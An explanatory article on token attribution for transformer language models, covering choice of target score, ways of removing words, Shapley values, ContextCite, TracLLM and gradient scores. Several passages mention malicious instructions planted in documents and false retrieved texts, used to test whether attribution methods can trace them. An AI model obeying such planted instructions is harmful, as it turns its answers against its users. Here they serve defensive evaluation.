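# Crediting a transformer's output to the words of its prompt: faithful scores and readable explanations

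## What does it mean to credit an output to the words of a prompt?

Token attribution is a family of techniques for explaining what a language model wrote. Each technique scores every token of the prompt by how much it contributed to a chosen piece of the output. A token is the unit of text the model reads, often a word or part of a word. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the text, with a stronger colour for a larger contribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes typical uses. Someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact wants to know whether the fact came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher studying a harmful answer wants to know which part of the input triggered it.

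The highlights come from image classification. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) trace the gradient-based methods back to Simonyan and colleagues, who computed how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to each pixel and drew the result as a map over the picture. Language researchers adopted both the mathematics and the display, although a word can't be dimmed gradually the way a pixel can.

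### One prompt through a transformer

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". GPT-2 is small and old, but like most language models since, it is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position in the text can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The steps below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

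A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Here it produces six, one per word, though it would split a rarer word into several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it at the input. GPT-2 adds another vector for the token's position, so the input for "dog" in fifth place differs from the input for "dog" in second. (Many later models supply the position inside the attention step instead.) Gaperon, the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, uses a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

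From here on, every position carries one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each block reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, set out this view in 2021, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it as the proposition that the stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model pass information across layers and positions. Before a block reads the vector, a normalization step rescales it. The common version subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift.

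Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the reading position $i$ with the key of each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

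$d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the weights used at any one position are positive and sum to one. Suppose a head at "from" puts 0.6 on "dog", 0.3 on "stop" and spreads 0.1 over the other four tokens. It then mixes the six value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by one more matrix and adds the result to the running vector at "from".

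A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows attention. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. It handles each position separately, so the MLP at "from" can transform what attention has brought there but cannot bring in information from other positions.

When the last layer has finished, the model takes the vector at "from", the only position with access to all six tokens, normalizes it and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit $z_w$. A final softmax turns logits into next-token probabilities:

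$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The software picks a token, say "barking", appends it to the text and runs the model again on seven tokens.

Since every block only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logit of "barking" as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding of the last token. The sum is exact if one treats the divisor in the final normalization as a constant. The terms correspond to parts of the model, not to words, and nearly all of them depend on several words together. What an MLP in a late layer adds at "from" is a nonlinear function of "dog", "stop" and the other words, and the sum doesn't divide that contribution among them. Even the vector at "dog" contains some information from "stop" and "the" after the first layer.

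### Which number is to be explained

An attribution supplies the missing shares. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, define it for a single step of generation as a function that takes the model, the generated token and all the tokens before it, and returns one score for each of those earlier tokens:

$$(f,\; x_t,\; (x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})) \;\mapsto\; (s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

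The list for "barking" has six entries. A positive entry normally means that its token raised the output, and a negative entry that its token lowered it, though some methods give only sizes, without signs. The list doesn't show how the model got from "dog" to "barking", because many different mechanisms could give "dog" a high score.

"The generated token" is still too loose a description of the thing to explain. In practice a method works on a single number, the target score, and the model offers several for the same token. The logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability are the usual candidates. They look interchangeable, because for any one prompt all three put the possible next words in the same order. They do not respond to the input in the same way. Write $\nabla$ for the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each number in the input changes. Then

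$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w .$$

The subtracted sum is the average movement of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. A word in the prompt that raises every logit by the same amount therefore gets credit if the target is the logit of "barking", but none if the target is its probability, which hasn't changed. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. Real models have this problem too. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100, so a method whose scores must add up to the target ends up explaining that offset. The paper avoids this by first subtracting the average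 logit of the vocabulary.

Nguyen measured how much the choice of target score changes the ranking of prompt tokens. He used 120 short factual questions, the model OLMoE-1B-7B and a single attribution method, Integrated Gradients. He compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. By the equation above, the gradients of log-probability and probability differ only by the factor $p_w$, which is the same for every token of the prompt. Their rankings still differ because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one, and $p_w$ changes along the way. The exact figures may well not carry over to other settings, since they come from one method, one model and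 short answers, but the algebra does.

Studies sometimes change the target between methods. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the raw logit for its gradient methods and the probability for its erasure method, so a difference between the two kinds of score could come from the method or the target.

One way to remove the common shift is to explain the difference between two logits. The shift cancels, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. This also changes the question to one that suits language better, because choosing the next word settles its grammar, topic and tone all at once. When Yin and Neubig explained "barking" on its own, the largest score went to "from", the word just before it. When they explained "barking" rather than "crying", the credit moved to "dog", and for "barking" rather than "walking"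 it moved to "stop". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of target, the log-odds of the answer HIGH against LOW. *ABLE* (2026) computes a separate attribution for each option of a multiple-choice question, so one question yields a table of scores.

A target need not concern any particular word. Besides a version for single logits, Liu and colleagues offer one that identifies which tokens most affect the whole distribution over next words, and another for the model's confidence, meaning how sharply peaked that distribution is. The distribution version suits translation, where several phrasings may be equally good and scores for just one would be a little arbitrary.

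For a whole response, the standard target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum. Because the earlier words of the response are now inputs as well as outputs, we must also choose whether they can receive credit. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding text can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which makes a French adjective likely. If the French words stay in the input but cannot receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both answers are correct, but it is easy to mistake one for the other. On Nguyen's 120 questions, the model's own generated words received 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the question itself.

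### Three readings of one highlight

Suppose the target is settled and "dog" appears in dark red. A reader can still take the colour in at least three ways.

Crediting an output to a word may mean that the output's score would fall if the word were absent. The direct way to test this is leave-one-out, which means running the model on the full prompt, running it again without "dog", and subtracting the second score from the first. For a whole response, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio between the probability of the response given the prompt and its probability when the information in one token is missing. As that paper notes, a language model does not output the second probability. Someone has to decide how to represent a missing word, and deleting it is not a neutral choice because it can leave an ungrammatical prompt such as "Can you stop the from".

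The colour may instead mean that the score is sensitive to the word, so a slight shift in the word's embedding would change the target a lot. The gradient measures this sensitivity. For images, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) phrases the question as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contrasts it with "what makes this image a car?"

That plainer question is how to divide the model's score among the parts of the input. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, require the shares to add up to the score, a property called conservation. They use a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$, to show how an input's share differs from its sensitivity. The natural share of input $p$ is $x_p w_p$. Its sensitivity is $w_p^2$ (or the absolute value of $w_p$) whatever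 the value of $x_p$, so an input that is zero has no share in the score but can still be highly sensitive. In their photograph of a scooter, the empty street has high sensitivity because putting something shaped like a motorbike there would raise the "scooter" score.

In that linear model, setting an input to zero lowers the score by exactly $x_p w_p$, so asking what changes when an input is absent gives the same answer as asking how to divide the score among the inputs. Transformers are not linear, because attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. Two toy scores, each with two words, show that the answers can then differ. The two words supply the numbers $a$ and $b$, and an absent word supplies zero.

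| What one asks about each word | Score $a \times b$, with $a=2$, $b=3$ | Score: the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, with $a=b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall without it? | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| How fast does the score move if it changes slightly? | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| What is its share of the score? | 3 and 3 | ½ and ½ |

The shares here are averages over the two orders in which the words can be added to an empty input, though other rules of division exist. In the product, removing either word takes away the whole score of 6, so the two drops add up to 12. The other toy score resembles a prompt that makes the same point twice. Removing either word changes nothing, but removing both brings the score to zero. Ferrando and colleagues write that if removing a token leaves the logit or probability unchanged, one concludes that the token has no influence. That conclusion seems premature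 when another word can take the token's place.

Two attributions can differ sharply without either being miscalculated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or what quantity to divide among the features. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects, because most scores can be read that way only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

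### Faithful, plausible, readable

An explanation of a model's output can be good in more than one sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two that the literature on language processing had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. For token scores, this means how accurately the scores reflect what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also name readability as a distinct quality but do not define it. For highlighted text, readability is best understood as how easily and correctly a person can read the scores from the display.

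An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces a rationale for each decision of a separate model. The rationales will sound right because the generator learned to imitate human explanations, but they need not reflect how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes such a rationale for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for that judge.

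Heatmaps can have the same fault. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which Guided Backpropagation, a method for images, produced similar-looking maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. A map that looks much the same without the learned weights can hardly show what the network learned, even if it outlines the object neatly.

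The "barking" example comes close to the reverse case. The word "from" matters a great deal because, as Yin and Neubig point out, it rules out verbs without "-ing", and with them a large part of the vocabulary. But English speakers no longer notice this dependence, so a reader who wants to know why the model wrote "barking" will find a highlight on "from" unconvincing and may suspect a fault in the method. Yin and Neubig do not present the highlight as faithful but implausible, and they did not test whether its size is right.

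They also compared the scores with evidence fixed in advance by rules of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word that requires "themselves" is "teenagers". On GPT-2 and the somewhat larger GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores generally matched this evidence better than the plain scores, which did not always match it better than random numbers did. By the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, this test leans towards measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the rules specify which words a model ought to use, and a model could arrive at "themselves" by some other route.

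They object to using human judgement to test faithfulness because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though all the highlights would be false. Since an explanation simplifies, it will fail on some inputs, so they would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful.

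Making an explanation more readable can also make it less faithful. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* omits the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, from its displayed maps "for readability", though it states that the model still processed that text. This omission may hide a large share of the credit. In Nguyen's measurements on a different model, the template tokens received 36% of all the credit, more than the question did.

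## Why is it harder to remove a word than a pixel?

Leave-one-out requires taking "dog" out of the prompt. The corresponding step for a picture, removing a pixel, is fairly harmless. Software can darken a pixel by one percent, by half or completely, and the result is still a picture. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same colour, so removing one loses little information, and the others stay where they are.

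A token is harder to remove because it is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, which has no entry halfway between "dog" and nothing. One could shrink the token's embedding, but half the embedding of "dog" is not the embedding of any word, and no value of the embedding means "off". Nearby words also rarely repeat the information a word carries. For example, removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests explanations of models that take in a picture and a question together. It alters the picture's pixels and has the model encode the picture again, but it replaces question tokens with a padding token.

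A token may also be only part of a word. In one prompt from *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, each of five models split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age". Removing "age" leaves a different word, "Pass", so a score for "age" doesn't measure what "Passage" contributed. The fragments scored lower than "Question", which the models kept whole.

Blanking out letters before the tokenizer runs can change how the text is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this for models of DNA. The usual test replaces one letter at a time with N, for "unknown". HyenaDNA reads single letters, so only the evidence changes. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, which the Ns break up. By the time the test had replaced 20 to 50 letters, the input was already 1.28 to 1.67 times as long in tokens. The drop in DNABERT-2's output therefore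 reflects both the lost evidence and the changed segmentation.

Deleting a whole token avoids that problem but shifts every later token forward by one position. Without "dog", the word "from" is fifth instead of sixth, so GPT-2 gives it a different position vector. In models that supply position inside the attention step, the words on either side of the deleted token become closer together.

### What can stand in for a missing word

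Researchers have tried many stand-ins, and each changes the question.

| What happens to "dog" | What the model receives | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Can you stop the from", one token shorter | What if nobody had typed the word? |
| Mask token | A special token for a hidden word | What if some word stood here, but the model had no information on which? |
| Padding token | Filler that normally evens out the lengths of texts | What if the word were filler? |
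| End-of-text token | The marker between documents | What if one document ended here and another began? |
| Zero or mean vector | An embedding of zeros, or the average of many embeddings | What if this position supplied nothing, or only what is typical? |
| Blocked attention | The full prompt, but no other position can attend to "dog" | What if the rest of the computation had no access to the word? |
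| Replacement text | "Can you stop the baby from" | Why this output for "dog" rather than for "baby"? |

A mask token can stand in for a removed word only if the model learned to use it in training. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by filling in masked words, but GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as its reference because masks appeared many times in its model's training. It warns that GPT-style models never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information.

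A mask isn't neutral, even for a model trained with masks. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions. Appending extra masks to the input lowered the performance of one such model, LLaDA, by up to 23 percentage points in its base version and 27 in its instruction-tuned version. Appending repeated dots lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In another model, Dream, masks and dots had largely similar effects. These results are evidence against treating a mask as equivalent to no input, but we can't use them to estimate how much harm one mask does in place of a word, because the masks were added to a complete prompt.

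Software adds padding tokens so that texts of unequal length fit into one batch, and training normally ignores the model's predictions for them. Some models have no padding token, so *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) had to use the token for unknown words as padding in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A model's response to padding in the middle of a sentence is therefore largely accidental.

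The end-of-text token has a learned meaning, but one that makes it unsuitable as a filler for a removed word. Liu and colleagues avoid using start and end markers as fillers because they can become attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the attention weight whatever the text is about. Qwen models use one token for both padding and end of text, so filling with the padding token in these models also means filling with an end marker.

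GPT-2 still adds the position vector to an embedding of zeros, which seems the closest equivalent to a black pixel, and the normalization step rescales the result to the usual size before the first block uses it. Neither a vector of zeros nor an average of many embeddings is the embedding of an actual word.

Blocked attention leaves the text and the positions alone and cuts the connection. It can even be gradual. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token $j$ a setting $w_j$ between 0 (present) and 1 (blocked). For given query and key vectors, the attention weights become

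$$a'_{ij} = \frac{(1-w_j)\,a_{ij}}{\sum_k (1-w_k)\,a_{ik}} .$$

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so blocking one word raises the weights on the others. The head that puts 0.6 on "dog", 0.3 on "stop" and 0.1 on the other tokens has weights of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 when "dog" is half blocked. When "dog" is fully blocked, "stop" gets 0.75 and the other tokens get 0.25. Blocking also can't fully remove "from", because the model makes its prediction using the vector at that position, which starts out as the embedding of "from". Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to remove part of a token.

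### Damage as well as lost evidence

Researchers call an ungrammatical prompt such as "Can you stop the from" out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example of the problems this can cause in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose BERT learns from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain its label for "awful", a researcher replaces the word with a mask and compares the outputs. The input is now a lone mask, which wasn't in the dictionary, so the model never learned how to label it. Its output depends largely on its random starting weights and the training settings, so two models could give the same label to every word in the dictionary and still yield different scores for "awful".

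Hooker and colleagues had earlier objected that one can't tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs strengthening. For one particular trained model, the replacement unambiguously changed the output. But people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data, they argue, and with strange inputs it also reflects accidents of training. If deleting "dog" lowers the probability of "barking", the fall measures damage to the sentence as well as the loss of the word.

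They also compared how much accuracy models lose under five removal operators. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether film reviews are positive, with ten random seeds for each combination. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Each operator removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between operators came from how the tokens were removed.

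Blocked attention and the mask token did the least harm. On film reviews, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask with BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa. Averaging the predictions over replacement texts from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. This may be due more to misleading content than to strange input, since a model that fills in 80% of a favourable review can easily write an unfavourable one. Blocked attention needs no special token, but masks did well partly because BERT was originally trained with them, so that result doesn't carry over to models without a mask token.

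To make these strange inputs familiar to the model, they also trained it on a copy of every example with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on the altered inputs. The differences between operators almost vanished. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained model, so this method can't explain why a chatbot already in use gave a certain answer.

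Stand-ins can also differ when they fill the entire input. Integrated Gradients and related methods compare the prompt with an empty reference of this kind, for which the output should be near zero. Working with BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) measured the output for references of different lengths in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. A reference of 100 masks gave 0.07, while 100 padding tokens gave 1.12. With only one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40. They suggest that training had shifted the embedding for padding, whereas the mask had stood in for words of every kind. For GPT-style models without a mask, they suggest padding or the zero vector, both of which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes as unsuitable. An output near zero is weak evidence of neutrality, since a model can also produce it for an input it has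 never learned to handle.

### One word at a time, or every combination

Choosing an operator still leaves open which removals to compare. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens in the prompt, and let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Leave-one-out gives token $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) .$$

This takes one run on the full prompt and one more for each token. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, also considers what a token adds when other tokens are missing:

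$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] .$$

We can build up the prompt by adding its tokens one at a time, in any order, with each token keeping its place in the sentence. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the score when $i$ is added. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) sets out four conditions that only the Shapley value meets when the empty prompt scores zero. The shares add up to the full score, a property called conservation. Tokens with interchangeable effects get equal shares. A token that never changes the score gets a share of zero. If the target is a sum of two scores, each token's share is the sum of its shares for the two scores.

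If two words each supply the number 1, the earlier toy scores, $\min(1, a+b)$ and $a \times b$, become two simple cases.

| | Either word suffices | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither, one, both | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The first word added produces the whole change if either word suffices, and the second does if both are needed. Each word is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is ½ in both cases. Leave-one-out gives each word 0 if either suffices and 1 if both are needed, so its scores add up to 0 or 2 instead of 1.

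The Shapley value credits the words in both cases, but a reader who sees ½ and ½ can't tell whether either word is enough alone or both are needed. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, so it may be worth computing both scores.

Real prompts contain both patterns. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the release date of the second season of the series *Andor*. One passage states the date, and another is a planted instruction to output the same date. If either passage is removed, the model still has the other. The paper's example of joint need is the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the answer requires both.

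A passage may also repeat what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tests for this by removing each passage separately and measuring how much the log-probability of the answer drops. It ignores increases and divides each drop by the sum of the drops. If a passage has less than an equal share, the test attributes its content to the model's memory. But when two passages repeat each other, removing either one alone may not lower the probability. The test then attributes both to memory, even though the model may have taken the answer from the prompt.

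### Affordable approximations

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the prompt's tokens, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ tokens. The six-token prompt "Can you stop the dog from" needs 64 runs, and a thirty-token prompt needs more than a billion. Most practical methods therefore estimate the values, and many score sentences or passages instead of tokens.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to add the passages one by one in a few random orders and average the change in score each passage makes. Each order takes about as many runs as there are passages, and with few orders the averages are noisy. KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, instead removes many sets of tokens, records the scores, and uses regression to fit a sum with one number per token. Very small and very large sets count most in the fit, because a single token's effect is most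 visible there. With the right weighting, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

ContextCite also fits a sum, but it gives all sets equal weight. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the source text into sentences and delete a random selection of them, each subset being equally likely. They record the probability $p$ that the model would still write the same response, and they repeat this some dozens of times. Then they fit

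$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The logarithm on the left can take any value, which suits a linear fit better than a probability confined between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This is what makes the method cheap. Usually only a handful of sentences matter for a given statement, and for one text of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for a faithful fit.

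Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

The sum has no term for two sentences acting together. In the two-word cases above, the same kind of fit, without the logarithm or the penalty, gives each word ½ whether either word suffices or both are needed, just as the Shapley value does. But the fit is off by ¼ for every combination of the words, and an error like this is a useful sign that the effects don't simply add up.

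TracLLM computes fewer scores by starting with groups of passages. Suppose a document has 200 passages and we want the five that contributed most. The method halves the document until it has eight groups of 25 passages, estimates a Shapley value for each group, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It splits those in half, scores the ten new groups, keeps five again, and reaches single passages after six rounds of scoring. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages.

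Wang and colleagues also changed the averaging. A passage about Bob and Charlie adds little until the one about Alice and Bob is present, so the many orders that put it first dilute its score. They average only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. With enough orders, this changes the scores in the two-word cases above from ½ and ½ to 1 and 1. The words stand out more, but the scores no longer add up to the total change in the output, and two redundant words still get the same scores as two words that are both needed.

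The tests of these methods used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two kinds of text: documents with a malicious instruction planted five times, and collections of retrieved texts with five false ones added for each question. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were malicious.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Precision, false texts (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
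| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

Leave-one-out does poorly, as the two-word table predicts, because four other copies remain when one is removed. The result in the last row is more surprising. Giving the model one passage at a time and checking how probable the output is did about as well as TracLLM with roughly a hundredth of the computation. This works here because each planted text is generally enough by itself. It would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, which is the kind of case TracLLM's group scores are meant for. Wang and colleagues prove that their search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if any one of them suffices or if all are needed,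 as long as the search is set to return at least that many passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly by replacing the language model with a substitute. The method stores each token of the source text with a vector representing the words before it. To explain a word of the response, it finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding text and lets them vote on the next word. The number of steps needed to compute exact values for this vote grows only with the square of the number of tokens. Accuracy on two attribution benchmarks was 11 to 23% better than with earlier methods. Because the values describe the vote, they apply to the language model only to the extent that it behaves like the vote.

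Another way to reduce computation is to learn from removals and then compute the scores from the model's attention. According to *Jevidence* (2026), AT2 fits a weight for each attention head so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of random removals. *Jevidence* trains its own scorer on leave-one-out results.

Liaw and colleagues found a way to make the number of runs for leave-one-out independent of the prompt's length. Their adjustable blocking turns the target score into a smooth function of the settings $w_1,\dots,w_n$, which they expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the slopes for all tokens at once, and probes in random directions estimate the higher terms. If those terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, reaching an error of order $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs. So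 far they have tested this on a model with about a billion parameters and a prompt of 12 passages. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, but they say that running every removal may be faster in that setting.

### A token left unspecified

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids stand-ins altogether. To find the probability of the response $r$ when the token at position $i$ is missing, one puts every token $w$ of the vocabulary into the gap and averages the results, weighting each by how well it fits there. This average is the denominator of the score:

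$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w P(r \mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ at } i)\; P(w \mid \text{rest of prompt})} .$$

A GPT-style model gives the probability of a word based only on the words before it, but the weight must also depend on the words after it. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to the probability of $w$ given the earlier words, times the probability of the later words given the earlier words and $w$.

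Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words fit into "Can you stop the … from": "baby" with probability 0.5, "car" with 0.3 and "dog" with 0.2. Suppose also that the probability of "barking" coming next is 0.6 after "dog", 0.01 after "baby" and zero after "car". The weighted average probability of "barking" is 0.125, so the score for "dog" is log(0.6/0.125), about 1.57.

Because the average includes the original word $w$, the score can't exceed $-\log P(w \mid \text{rest of prompt})$, which here is log 5, or about 1.61. A word that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain therefore scores close to zero or below, however much the response depends on it. Unlike deletion, this score measures what the word adds to the information already in the other words.

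A score can also be negative, when the response would be more probable with other words in the gap. The fragment "age" in "Passage" scored below zero for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which favoured "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the word to "Sentence" or to the non-word "Passentence" turned the model's muddled reply about the launch of a space probe into a coherent one.

Every alternative is a token the model knows, and implausible ones hardly count, so this is probably the most natural of the ways to represent absence. It also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the six words of the "barking" prompt would need some 300,000 runs. According to the paper, restricting the sum to likely tokens should reduce that number. The paper tests the method on seven prompts and eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters. The method still varies one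 token at a time, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If a date appears twice in the prompt, neither mention will get much credit.

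## How does a score for a vector become a score for a word?

Using gradients takes much less computation than removing words, because one backward pass after an ordinary run gives a gradient for every token. Liu and colleagues timed this pass at 0.027 seconds for one prompt on a workstation graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the ordinary run.

GPT-2 represents each token, such as "dog", as a vector of 768 numbers, and larger models use several thousand. The backward pass computes a gradient entry for each of these numbers, so the six tokens of "Can you stop the dog from" have 4,608 entries in total. Highlighting the prompt requires a single score for each token, and there is more than one way to get that score from the token's 768 entries.

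### Norm or product

Let $x$ be a token's embedding and $g$ the gradient of the target score with respect to it. The gradient norm measures the size of $g$, using either the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Gradient times input multiplies each entry of $g$ by the matching entry of $x$ and adds the products, giving the dot product $x \cdot g$. *ABLE* uses this rule. When Liu and colleagues compare gradient times input with their own method, they take the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them.

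Two tokens with embeddings of only two numbers are enough to show the difference.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Gradient times input, products added | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm of products | 3.61 | 0.71 |

A matters about twice as much as B according to either gradient norm. According to the dot product, A lowered the score and B raised it by the same amount. A display that highlights only positive contributions would therefore leave A blank if it used the dot product, but make A the strongest word if it used either norm.

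The L2 norm of the gradient measures sensitivity. If the embedding shifts by a very small distance in the direction that changes the target most, the target changes by that distance times the norm. The dot product instead estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. It treats the model as linear, so that $f(x) - f(0) \approx x \cdot g$. For A, it estimates that the score would rise by 1. This estimate can be far off in a transformer because the gradient describes the model only near $x$.

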